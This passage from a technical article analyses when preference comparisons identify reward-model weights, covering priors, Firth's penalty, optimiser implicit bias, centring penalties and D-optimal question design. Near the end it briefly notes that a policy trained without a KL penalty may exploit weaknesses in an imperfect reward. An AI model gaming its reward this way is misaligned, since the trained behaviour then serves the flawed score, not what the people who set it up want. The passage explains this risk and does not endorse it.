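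With $\tau=1$ in the two-feature example, the prior standard deviation of $w_1-w_2$ is $\sqrt2$, and the posterior standard deviation is the same after 4 comparisons or 4 million. For the pair with difference (1, −1), the central 95% posterior interval for the preference probability runs from 6% to 94%. A ridge fit gives 50% for this pair, as it could for a pair that annotators had judged thousands of times and found evenly matched. Methods that train a policy to be pessimistic about uncertain rewards need the range, which the point estimate doesn't provide.

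If the prior isn't isotropic, the data can appear to inform an unidentified direction. Suppose the prior variance is 4 for the weight on correctness and 1 for the weight on length. Learning that the weights sum to $\ln3$ then raises the expected value of $w_1-w_2$ from 0 to 0.66. This matches the ridge result with the first feature doubled, since doubling a feature is equivalent to giving its original weight four times the prior variance. The annotators' choices inform only the sum, and the expected difference changes because the prior correlates the two. For any prior, the distribution of $u$ at a given $w_{\text{row}}$ is the same before and after seeing the data.

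A flat prior doesn't remove the need to make a choice, because the posterior would also be flat along $u$. It therefore could not be a probability distribution, and a sampler would drift along $u$ indefinitely.

### Firth's penalty repairs separation and nothing else

Firth's penalty is a standard remedy for separation in logistic regression. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, so the fit maximises

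$$L(w)+\frac12\log\det\left(X^{\top}DX\right),$$

where $D$ again contains the values $p_k(1-p_k)$. As separated weights grow, the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the determinant falls towards zero. The penalty then outweighs the small remaining gain in likelihood.

With a single weight and a feature difference of 1, the penalty amounts to adding half a win and half a loss. If the item with the larger feature value wins $m$ of $n$ comparisons, the estimate is

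$$\hat w=\log\frac{m+\frac12}{n-m+\frac12}.$$

In the example where annotators rejected the answer containing a slur in all 12 pairs, suppose that the two answers in each pair differed in nothing else. Firth's penalty then gives the slur a weight of $-\ln25\approx-3.2$, which predicts a 96% chance of rejection instead of certainty.

If $X$ has an unidentified direction, the determinant in Firth's penalty is zero for every $w$. Its logarithm is then undefined, so there is no penalised likelihood to maximise. The analyst has to remove the unidentified directions first, for example with a constraint, and Firth's penalty doesn't determine which constraint to use. For the four unanimous comparisons with difference (1, 1), the penalty would set the sum of the weights to $\ln9$ once the analyst had chosen how to divide that sum between them.

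When Firth's penalty is defined, it also doesn't depend on the units of the features, because rescaling them multiplies the determinant by a constant, which adds a constant to the objective. Li and Xu note that the penalised problem is generally not convex, so an optimiser may stop at a local solution.

### Artificial wins and losses

People who maintain rankings sometimes add invented results to the data. They can include a dummy item with a reward of zero and give every real item $\varepsilon$ wins and $\varepsilon$ losses against it, where $\varepsilon$ may be a fraction. The win graph is then strongly connected, so by Ford's condition the fit is finite and unique.

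These results act much like a ridge penalty. For an item with reward $r$, they add

$$-\varepsilon\left[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\right]\approx\varepsilon\left(2\ln2+\frac{r^2}{4}\right)$$

to the negative log-likelihood when $r$ is small. For large $r$ the penalty grows in proportion to $|r|$ instead of its square, so it shrinks extreme scores less. In the earlier example with two separate pairs, letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives the same scores as requiring a zero sum within each pair, and so does a vanishing ridge penalty.

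In 2000, Conner and Grant proposed a version without a dummy item. It adds $\varepsilon$ wins in each direction to every pair of items, including pairs that were never compared. Yan's *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) shows that the ranking can depend on $\varepsilon$. In his example, item 1 beat item 2 twice and lost once, item 1 beat item 4 once, and item 4 beat item 3 twice and lost once. The ranking is 1, 2, 4, 3 with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1, 4, 2, 3 with $\varepsilon=0.5$.

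Yan instead adds the artificial results only to pairs that have already met. He proves that a unique finite estimate then exists exactly when the comparison graph is connected. This remedy is better targeted because it fixes separation without hiding the lack of a unique finite estimate when two groups have never met. In his example the ranking is now 1, 2, 4, 3 for all six values of $\varepsilon$ he tries, from 0.001 to 2. The ranking is the same for every positive $\varepsilon$, since item 2 ranks above item 4 whenever $(1+\varepsilon)^2>\varepsilon(2+\varepsilon)$, which always holds. The predicted probabilities are much less stable. The chance that item 1 beats item 4 falls from 99.9% at $\varepsilon=0.001$ to 60% at $\varepsilon=2$.

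He also claims in his theorem that the artificial results never change a ranking that was already well defined, which is too strong. Suppose A beat B in 90 of 100 comparisons and beat C in 10 of 11. Without artificial results, the odds in A's favour are 9 to 1 against B and 10 to 1 against C, so B ranks above C. With $\varepsilon=1$, the odds become 91 to 11 and 11 to 2, or about 8.3 and 5.5 to 1, and C moves above B. The order switches at $\varepsilon\approx0.14$. The claim holds only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the data.

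### Gradient descent preserves the starting point

Even without a penalty or a prior, an optimiser has to start somewhere. Gradient descent changes the weights by

$$w(t+1)=w(t)+\eta\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k)\,x_k ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every step is a combination of difference vectors, so it has no component along an unidentified direction. If $Xv=0$, then $v\cdot w(t)$ keeps its initial value throughout training.

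When finite estimates exist and the steps are small enough, gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, which is also the limit of the ridge estimate as the penalty goes to zero. From another starting point, it converges to the minimum-norm solution plus the part of the starting point that the data do not identify. In the two-feature example, starting at (2, 0) leads to (1.55, −0.45), and starting at (0, 2) leads to (−0.45, 1.55). These solutions have the same training loss, but for the feature difference (1, −1) they predict preference probabilities of 88% and 12%.

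If training starts from random Gaussian weights, the final weights along the unidentified directions are a random draw from the initialisation distribution. Over repeated runs, the weights would spread out in those directions just as they do under an isotropic Gaussian prior. A developer who trains only once sees one draw and has no sign that it was random.

The argument also covers training with random batches or momentum, because each step is still a combination of difference vectors. It doesn't cover Adam, a common optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the first feature is doubled, so that every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1). Adam rescales the two entries to the same size and moves the weights along (1, 1). Starting from zero, the weights reach (0.37, 0.37), and the model's predicted probability that the shorter,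 more correct answer is preferred is 59%, compared with 66% under gradient descent.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which gradually removes the influence of their starting values. *Reward Modeling*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, lists a variant of Adam as the default optimiser and a default weight decay of zero. With those settings, nothing in the objective pulls the unidentified part of the last layer towards zero.

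In a full neural network, the starting point also affects the features. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. On their two preference datasets, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy across the 25 models was at most 0.8 percentage points at any model size. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. We would expect this disagreement if the comparisons left much of the reward undetermined. But it doesn't cleanly measure unidentified directions, because the seed also changed the features and the pretraining sample, and directions that the data determine only weakly would add to it.

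### Gradient descent on separated data

Under separation, the weights grow without limit and the question becomes which direction they take. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answer it for complete separation. From any starting point and with a small enough step,

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ subject to } x_k\cdot w\ge1\text{ for all }k ,$$

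where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The vector $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction. Among all weight vectors of length 1, the one in this direction makes the smallest reward difference in favour of a chosen answer as large as possible. Zhao compares its role to that of the minimum-norm solution in linear regression.

This happens because the factor $1-p_k$ is close to $e^{-x_k\cdot w}$ when the fit is good. As the weights grow, the comparisons with the smallest reward differences have exponentially larger gradients than the rest, so they eventually determine the direction of the weights. For example, if the difference vectors are (1, 1) and (3, 1), the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), and a thousand more comparisons with difference (3, 1) would not change it.

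The direction converges very slowly. Its error falls only like $1/\log t$ for almost all datasets, while the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$. A ridge penalty that shrinks to zero leads to the same direction, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and others in 2004. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam reached zero training errors but settled on a different direction.

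Only the direction of the weights is independent of the starting point. In the two-feature example with four unanimous answers, gradient descent from (2, 0) gives weights $(a+1,a-1)$, whose direction tends to (1, 1) as $a$ grows without limit. But the log-odds for the pair with difference (1, −1) are always 2, so the model predicts 88% after any amount of training. Wherever the maximum-margin vector gives two answers equal rewards, the part of the weights that doesn't grow can still determine which one gets the higher reward.

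Preference data are often only partly separated. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, prove that any dataset splits uniquely into two parts. One part has a single finite optimum within the span of its difference vectors, and gradient descent from zero converges to it within that span. The other part is separable, and the weights grow along its maximum-margin direction perpendicular to that span. In the slur example, if the 12 pairs differ only in the slur feature, the weights on the other features converge provided the other 9,988 comparisons overlap. The weight on slurs falls by about 2.3 each time the developer trains ten times as long.

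The stopping time then limits the size of the weights, as a penalty would. Ji and Telgarsky show that the weights at each point in training approach the best weights of the same length, which a ridge penalty of suitable strength would also give. Held-out loss can be a misleading guide to when to stop. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between passes 50 and 4,000 through the data, but its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing weights made the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes.

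### Centring rewards near zero

Some developers of language-model rewards add a penalty to constrain each prompt's free constant. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced one to combine several reward models. Suppose one model scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 0 and 2. Taking the lower score for each answer gives 0 and 2, so the second answer wins. If the second model's constant for this prompt were 10 higher, it would score the answers 10 and 12. The lower scores would then be 5 and 4, and the first answer would win. The minimum and the median are meaningful only if all the models use the same constant.

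Their remedy penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison. (The published formula adds the penalty to a log-likelihood that they maximise, which must be a slip in the sign.) *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty to train a reward model for mathematical reasoning from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\lambda(r_w+r_l)^2 ,$$

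where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

If each prompt has just two answers and the reward is unrestricted, the penalty works as intended. The likelihood fixes the difference between the two rewards and the penalty sets their sum to zero, so they become equal and opposite without any loss of fit. This is not possible when there are three answers and every pair is compared. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 have pair sums of 1, 0 and −1, and the penalty can bring these sums closer to zero overall only by shrinking the differences between the rewards.

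With shared features, centring can also change weights unrelated to a constant. Suppose every comparison in the two-feature example is between answers with features (3, 2) and (2, 1). The sum of their rewards is $5w_1+3w_2$. The centred fit sets this sum to zero and keeps $w_1+w_2=\ln3$, which gives weights of (−1.65, 2.75). The weight on correct claims is then negative, and the model predicts a 1% probability that the shorter, more correct answer is preferred. A constant feature in the model would prevent this by absorbing the sum. But if the pairs' average features varied, the penalty would still favour weights that gave every pair the same average reward.

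*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* reports that the penalty improves the separation between good and bad answers, citing their well-separated reward distributions as evidence. Centring can produce such distributions without improving the ranking of answers to any prompt. If the rewards are 5 and 4 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for another, the bad answer to the first scores higher than the good answer to the second. After centring, both good answers score 0.5 and both bad ones −0.5. Centring is a reasonable convention if every pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, because zero then lies between the two for every prompt, but not if one prompt has better answers than the other.

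Use of the penalty varies. Hugging Face offers it as an option in TRL, with a recommended coefficient of 0.01, but leaves it off by default. *BaseReward* (2025), which trains a reward model for text and images, tested coefficients from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default configuration. In either case, a test on pairs that share a prompt would not have revealed wrong constants.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats TRL's option as an implementation of a different operation, which subtracts the average reward of the policy's answers to a prompt from each reward for that prompt. Subtracting an average after training shifts all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount, so the ranking of its answers stays the same. TRL's option is a penalty applied during training, so it can also change how the model ranks two answers to the same prompt.

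## What happens when the data only just determine the weights, and which comparisons help?

Real features are rarely exact copies of one another, and real comparison graphs often have a few links between their parts. The weights are then identifiable, but the estimates can still be too imprecise to use. More answers to the same questions would eventually make the estimates precise enough, but adding a few answers to a different question usually gets there much sooner.

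### Small eigenvalues give large errors

Let $H=X^{\top}DX$ be the information matrix, with the true probabilities in $D$. With many comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately normal around the true weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$. If $H$ has unit eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $h_j$, the variance of an estimated contrast is

$$\operatorname{Var}(c\cdot\hat w)\approx c^{\top}H^{-1}c=\sum_j\frac{(c\cdot v_j)^2}{h_j}.$$

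The variance along $v_j$ is $1/h_j$. It grows without limit as the eigenvalue $h_j$ falls towards zero, and at zero the direction is unidentified.

Take answers described by correct claims and length in hundreds of words, and suppose annotators judge two pairs, with differences $(1,1)$ and $(1,1+\varepsilon)$. If $a$ and $b$ are the fitted log-odds for these pairs, then

$$w_2=\frac{b-a}{\varepsilon},\qquad w_1=a-w_2 .$$

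The estimate of $w_2$ divides a small, noisy difference by a small number. When annotators judge both pairs equally often, the smaller eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix $M$ is about $\varepsilon^2/8$. If $\varepsilon$ is ten times smaller, the same precision therefore requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

Let $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the second pair differs by 110 words instead of 100. Annotators judge each pair 400 times, and the true weights are (1.10, 0), which give a 75% preference in both. Suppose the first pair produces exactly 300 wins for the longer, more correct answer. The result then depends on the second pair:

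| Wins in the second pair | Weights | Pair with difference (1, 1) | Pair with difference (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292 | (2.14, −1.04) | 75% | 96% |
| 300 | (1.10, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| 308 | (0.00, 1.10) | 75% | 25% |

Eight wins is less than one standard deviation of the count, so chance determines whether annotators seem to care about correctness or length. The standard error is 3.3 for $w_1-w_2$ but only 0.12 for the log-odds of the (1, 1) pair.

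A ridge penalty hides the problem. With $\lambda=1$ and 300 wins in both pairs, the fit returns (0.61, 0.46) and predicts 54% for the last column. The penalty dominates along any eigenvector of $H$ whose eigenvalue is well below $\lambda$, and the smaller eigenvalue here is 0.18. A prediction can therefore come mostly from the penalty even when $X$ has full rank.

Asking annotators about a pair with difference (1, −1) works far better than repeating the old questions. Twenty answers would cut the standard error of $w_1-w_2$ to about 0.5. Reaching the same precision with the original pairs would take about 34,000 answers in total.

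### Two groups with few links

Weak links between groups have the same effect on free scores. Suppose annotators have compared the items within each of two groups so often that all the reward differences inside the groups are known. Only the offset between the groups remains uncertain. A comparison that crosses between them, with true choice probability $p$, contributes $p(1-p)$ to the information about this offset, which is at most 1/4. With $m$ crossing comparisons,

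$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{offset})\approx\frac{1}{\sum p(1-p)}\ge\frac4m .$$

The standard error is at least 1 with 4 crossing comparisons, 0.5 with 16 and 0.2 with 100. If the standard error is 1 and the estimated gap between two items in different groups is zero, the 95% interval for the choice probability runs from 12% to 88%.

When very few comparisons link two groups, the estimated offset between them may be infinite. This happens whenever all the linking comparisons favour the same group, which is certain with one comparison and has a one in eight chance with four evenly matched ones.

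### How the comparison graph affects the error

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) bounds the error of free scores in terms of the comparison graph. The bounds cover the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. They assume that the researcher chooses the pairs in advance, the graph is connected, the noise scale is known, and the true scores sum to zero and lie within a known range.

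If $\hat r$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate for $N$ items and $n$ comparisons, they show that, in expectation,

$$\frac1n\lVert X(\hat r-r)\rVert^2\lesssim\frac Nn,\qquad \lVert\hat r-r\rVert^2\lesssim\frac{N}{\lambda_2 n}.$$

Here $\lesssim$ hides a constant that depends on the range of the scores, and $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $M$, which is the Laplacian divided by $n$. The left-hand inequality bounds the average squared error on the pairs annotators compared, and its bound is the same for every connected graph. The right-hand inequality bounds the error in the scores themselves, and its bound depends heavily on the graph. A developer who tests a leaderboard only on the kinds of pairs already in the data could therefore miss a large error in the score gap between two weakly linked groups.

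The bound on the scores can be very pessimistic because it treats every direction as if it were the weakest. When all the items are about equally good, the expected total squared error in large samples is $4/n$ times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues of $M$. For 100 items, the two calculations give the following numbers of comparisons for a fixed total error, relative to comparing every pair equally often:

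| Comparison graph | From the bound | From all the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 1 | 1 |
| One item against each of the others | 2 | 2 |
| Two groups of 50, with 1% of comparisons between them | 50 | 1.5 |
| A chain, with each item against the next | 2,000 | 34 |

In the two-group graph, only one of the 99 nonzero eigenvalues is small, so the total error is modestly higher. But the factor of 50 does apply to the difference between the two groups' average scores. An analyst who needs that difference should check its standard error rather than the total error.

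Li and Xu extend the more accurate calculation to general linear rewards. They prove that, once the sample is large enough, no estimator's worst-case expected squared error can be much smaller than $\operatorname{tr}(M^{-1})/n$, where $\operatorname{tr}(M^{-1})$ is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of $M$. Maximum likelihood reaches this rate with high probability, up to logarithmic factors and factors depending on the odds limit $B$. Li and Xu make the same assumptions here as in their existence theorem, including a correct model and independent answers.

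The sample size at which maximum likelihood becomes this accurate depends on the effective rank,

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1})}{\lVert H^{-1}\rVert},$$

where the denominator is the largest eigenvalue of $H^{-1}$. The effective rank is close to 1 when one weak direction causes almost all the variance, and it equals $d$ when all directions are equally precise. If $B$ and the coherence level stay bounded, the sufficient sample size grows roughly like $d^{3/2}$ when the effective rank is high and $d^2$ when it is near 1. Earlier results required more and more comparisons as the smallest eigenvalue approached zero. In Li and Xu's result, near-dependence still makes the estimate inaccurate, but for a given $d$ there is a limit to how much it can delay the point at which maximum likelihood is about as accurate as any method could be.

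An accurate estimate can require many more comparisons than a finite one. In one of Li and Xu's simulations, the reward had 50 features and the candidate questions were much less informative in one direction than in the others. Most datasets with up to about 150 comparisons had no finite estimate, and the typical error came close to the value given by the large-sample formula only at about 1,650 comparisons. Between those sizes the formula understated the error, so the standard errors reported with a finite estimate may be unreliable. Firth's penalty gave more stable estimates, with errors that approached the formula's value as the sample grew beyond about 450 comparisons.

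### Margin and connectivity

For neural rewards there is no fixed feature matrix whose eigenvalues we could compute. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use a ratio that applies to any class of reward functions. For two functions $f$ and $g$ in the class, let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the reward differences they assign to a pair. In its general form, the connectivity degree is

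$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

A low value means that two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs while disagreeing strongly on the test pairs. The value is zero if they can agree exactly on the training pairs and still differ on the test pairs. For free scores and uniformly drawn test items, the measure is proportional to $\lambda_2$. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ after rescaling the features so that the second-moment matrix of the test differences is the identity. The measure therefore doesn't depend on the features' units, unlike the eigenvalues of $M$ without this rescaling.

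In the example with differences (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the connectivity degree is 0.0012 if the test pairs differ by (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. It would be 1 if the differences had the same distribution in the test pairs as in the training pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in test reward differences is at most a constant times $C/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$, where $C$ measures the complexity of the class and falls as the sample grows. They assume that the true reward belongs to the class, that all rewards in the class are bounded, and that the preference data follow a Bradley-Terry model with that true reward. A companion result says that for any $k>0$,

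$$\text{accuracy}\ge P\big(|\Delta r^*|\ge k\big)-\text{const}\cdot\frac{C}{k^2\lambda_{\text{conn}}},$$

where $\Delta r^*$ is the true reward difference, or margin, for a test pair. Pairs with large margins are easier to rank because a moderate error won't reverse their order.

One experiment used 16 artificial items as both prompts and responses, with a small neural network as the true reward $r^*$. Spreading the rewards evenly without changing their order raised accuracy, especially in small samples. The experiment varied connectivity by drawing rejected responses with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$, so negative values of $\alpha$ favour obviously bad responses and positive values favour good ones. The estimated connectivity was 3.3 at $\alpha=0$, but only 0.03 at $\alpha=-16$ and 0.006 at $\alpha=16$. These figures use the variance of test scores as the denominator, so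 they can exceed 1. Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy wasn't always good when connectivity was high. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

They also trained linear rewards on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. All were tested on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by another reward model:

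| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity helps explain differences in accuracy that margins alone do not. The evidence is thin. It covers only four datasets, one from the same source as the test data, and PKU-SafeRLHF gives higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The theorem also concerns the true reward's margins, whereas the table reports learned ones. A margin of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with models that misrank 18% to 26% of the test pairs. If the training data were separated or nearly so, these margins may largely reflect when training stopped.

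### Finding the weak directions

A developer can look for these problems before paying for more labels. The easiest check is to list the connected components of the comparison graph and count the comparisons that link each large cluster to the rest. For free scores, a cluster with only a few links needs attention even if the graph is connected.

With features, the next step is a singular value decomposition of $X$. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $X^{\top}X$, and the right singular vectors with small singular values give the combinations of weights that the data barely determine. In the example with 800 comparisons, the singular values are 41 and 0.98. The smaller one belongs to the direction (0.72, −0.69), which raises the weight on correctness while lowering the weight on length, or the reverse. Rounding error usually turns singular values that are exactly zero into tiny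 positive numbers, so software treats values below some tolerance as zero.

Singular values alone can mislead because, like ridge estimates, they depend on the features' units. A developer who cares about a particular prediction should therefore check its contrast $c$. If the projection of $c$ onto the row space of $X$ differs from $c$, the data don't determine the contrast. If the two are equal, the contrast's standard error is $\sqrt{c^{\top}H^{\dagger}c}$, where $H^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $H$, computed with fitted probabilities in place of the true ones. The projection check has to come first because this formula gives a finite standard error even for an undetermined contrast.

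This check can also save money. If no prediction that matters depends on a weak direction, there is no need to measure it.

### How many new comparisons are needed

With free scores and $K$ components, connecting the graph takes at least $K-1$ new comparisons, because each comparison joins at most two components. With features, each new difference vector raises the rank of $X$ by at most one, so we need as many new vectors as the null space has dimensions. None of these vectors can be a linear combination of the old rows and the other new vectors.

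The earlier matrix with rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) leaves only the direction (−2, 1, −1) unidentified. A question with difference (1, 0, 0) removes the ambiguity because its dot product with that direction is nonzero (−2). A question with difference (1, 3, 1) doesn't help because it is the sum of the two existing rows.

These are counts of distinct questions. One answer to each makes the weights identifiable but leaves the data separated, so the weights still have no finite estimate. If the true odds on a new question are 3 to 1, it takes 11 answers to that question to bring the chance of a unanimous result below 5%.

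The minimum number of links also leaves no way to test them. In the four-item example, annotators had compared A with B and C with D, with gaps of 1.10 and 0.69. If they now prefer A to C 70% of the time, the fitted log-odds are 0.85. The model predicts a log-odds of 0.44 for B over D, or 61%. Comparing B with D would test that prediction, while more comparisons of A with C would only make the estimated offset more precise.

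The placement of links matters when there are many groups. MultiPref has 5,323 prompts, so putting them on a common scale with unrestricted rewards would take at least 5,322 comparisons between prompts, even if the responses to each prompt were already connected. Suppose annotators answer each linking question 4 times with roughly even odds, which gives each link a standard error of 1. If the links form a chain, the errors add up and the standard error between the first and last prompts is about 73. If every prompt is linked to one common reference answer, it is at most about 1.4 between any two prompts. (Both figures ignore uncertainty within prompts.)

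However, the reference answer works only because the Bradley-Terry model turns win rates into distances. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that a connected graph isn't always enough under weaker assumptions. One example is the noisy sorting model, in which the better item has the same chance of winning however large the gap. If two answers each beat the reference 75% of the time, they get equal scores under Bradley-Terry, but under noisy sorting either could be better. Some direct comparisons between the other prompts would make the scale less dependent on the model.

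### Choosing questions with D-optimal design

When there are many possible questions, a D-optimal design chooses those that make the determinant of the information matrix as large as possible. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence region for the weights. Adding one question with difference $x$ and predicted probability $p$ changes the determinant by a simple factor:

$$\det\!\big(H+p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}\big)=\det(H)\,\big[1+p(1-p)\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x\big].$$

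The term $x^{\top}H^{-1}x$ is the current variance of the log-odds for the new question. The best question is therefore one whose log-odds are uncertain but whose answer isn't a foregone conclusion. With the 800 comparisons above and weights of (1.10, 0), some candidates compare as follows:

| Difference | Standard error of log-odds | Predicted probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.12 | 75% | 1.00 |
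| (0, 1) | 1.6 | 50% | 1.67 |
| (1, −1) | 3.3 | 75% | 3.1 |
| (2, −2) | 6.7 | 90% | 5.0 |
| (6, −6) | 20 | 99.9% | 1.6 |

Doubling the difference from (1, −1) to (2, −2) helps, but with (6, −6) the answer is too predictable to be worth much.

Simpler rules can choose badly. Entropy sampling picks the question whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. It would pick (0, 1) from the table, and from a larger pool it might pick two answers with identical features. Their difference is the zero vector, so comparing them gives no information about the weights. Picking the largest predicted reward difference would select (6, −6). Maximising the determinant of $X^{\top}X$, which ignores $p$, would also select (6, −6).

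D-optimality also has a weakness because it relies on the current estimate. In this example the standard error of $w_1-w_2$ is 3.3, so the predicted 90% probability for (2, −2) is very uncertain. A cautious developer would ask several questions of different sizes and refit before choosing more.

D-optimality also treats all the weights as equally worth learning. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that A-optimality instead minimises the average variance of the weights. The A-optimal choice therefore depends on the features' units. The D-optimal choice does not, because rescaling the features multiplies every determinant by the same constant. If only one contrast matters, minimising its variance directly is better than using either criterion.

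Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply D-optimality to the last layer of neural reward models. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design methods applied to the last layer gave state-of-the-art performance and were stable across setups. One version of their D-optimal rule also counts the information in comparisons already collected, which matters for small batches because the information matrix of a batch with fewer comparisons than features always has a determinant of zero.

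Finding the best batch exactly is intractable for a large pool, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They start with every candidate included, calculate how fast the determinant would fall if each one's weight were reduced, and keep those with the largest effect. Because this scores each comparison separately, it can pick several that carry much the same information.

Retraining the network also changes the features, so a question chosen for the old last layer may be less useful for the new one. Liu and colleagues point out that the quality of such local approximations has not been fully studied. Bayesian methods can instead choose the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about the parameters. With a proper prior, this criterion gives a reason to ask about an unidentified direction, since the data haven't reduced the uncertainty there at all. But these methods need samples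 from the posterior distribution, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that this requirement restricted an influential 2020 method to low-dimensional rewards, such as linear ones.

Li and Xu give an idea of how many answers an optimal design needs. They used a survey in which employees of the University of California, Davis, chose between hypothetical flights that differed in price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether they were non-stop. Their model had 24 weights because it let the value of these features vary with the respondent's characteristics. They then selected questions by D-optimal design from 17,616 candidates, which combined 367 respondents with 48 flight pairs for each destination. They simulated the answers using weights fitted to the real survey.

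With 24 to 48 answers, a finite estimate almost never existed. With about 192, one nearly always existed, but its error was still well above the value given by the large-sample formula. The error of Firth's estimate nearly matched that value at 576 answers. So even a well-chosen list of questions can need many times more answers than there are weights. The study didn't include randomly chosen questions, so we can't tell from it how many answers the design saved.

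### Comparing answers to different prompts

In language-model data, the missing comparisons are usually between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons can connect the graph, and they can include differences in prompt features, which always cancel when both answers share a prompt. Rewards can also differ more across prompts. If rewards have variance $\tau_w^2$ among answers to the same prompt and $\tau_b^2$ between prompts, the mean squared reward difference rises from $2\tau_w^2$ within a prompt to $2(\tau_w^2+\tau_b^2)$ across prompts.

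Shen and colleagues report that including cross-prompt comparisons significantly improved labelling efficiency in their active-learning experiments. In their earlier paper, which traced the regression form of Bradley-Terry to Springall, they argued that more varied comparisons can improve annotation quality. Variety helps only up to a point, because a comparison between an excellent answer and a terrible one is nearly as uninformative across prompts as within one.

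People may also find comparisons across prompts harder. To judge whether a poem responds to its prompt better than an answer about taxes responds to a different one, annotators need a common standard, and they may not have one. If their judgments are noisier across prompts than within them, a model with a single noise scale will underestimate the offsets between prompts.

With enough comparisons linking the prompts, the data can reveal whether noise differs across and within prompts. Suppose A and B answer one prompt and C and D another, with the same gaps as before. Annotators prefer A to C 62% of the time, a log-odds of 0.5. With equal noise, the model predicts a log-odds of 1.19 for A over D, or 77%. If annotators choose A only 70% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85. The known gap of 0.69 between C and D then appears as only 0.35 (0.85 − 0.5), which suggests that noise is about twice as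 large across prompts. Correcting for this doubles the estimated gap between A and C from 0.5 to 1.0. With only one of these two linking comparisons, the developer couldn't separate the noise from the offset.

A second noise scale doesn't help if annotators are answering a different question from the one intended. They might prefer the tax answer because tax advice is more useful than poetry, or the poem because its prompt was harder. Either preference would enter the reward as a property of the prompt. So the instructions have to define the comparison, for example as which answer serves its own user better. Different instructions could give different offsets even if everyone agrees about every pair of answers to the same prompt.

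## When does the ambiguity change what a trained policy does?

Developers usually fit a reward in order to train a policy, which chooses a response to each prompt. Two rewards that fit the comparisons equally well can produce identical or opposite policies, depending on whether the policy has to choose between responses whose reward difference the data don't determine.

### Prompt constants cancel

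The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises departures from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. For a single prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward.

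To find the optimum, define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

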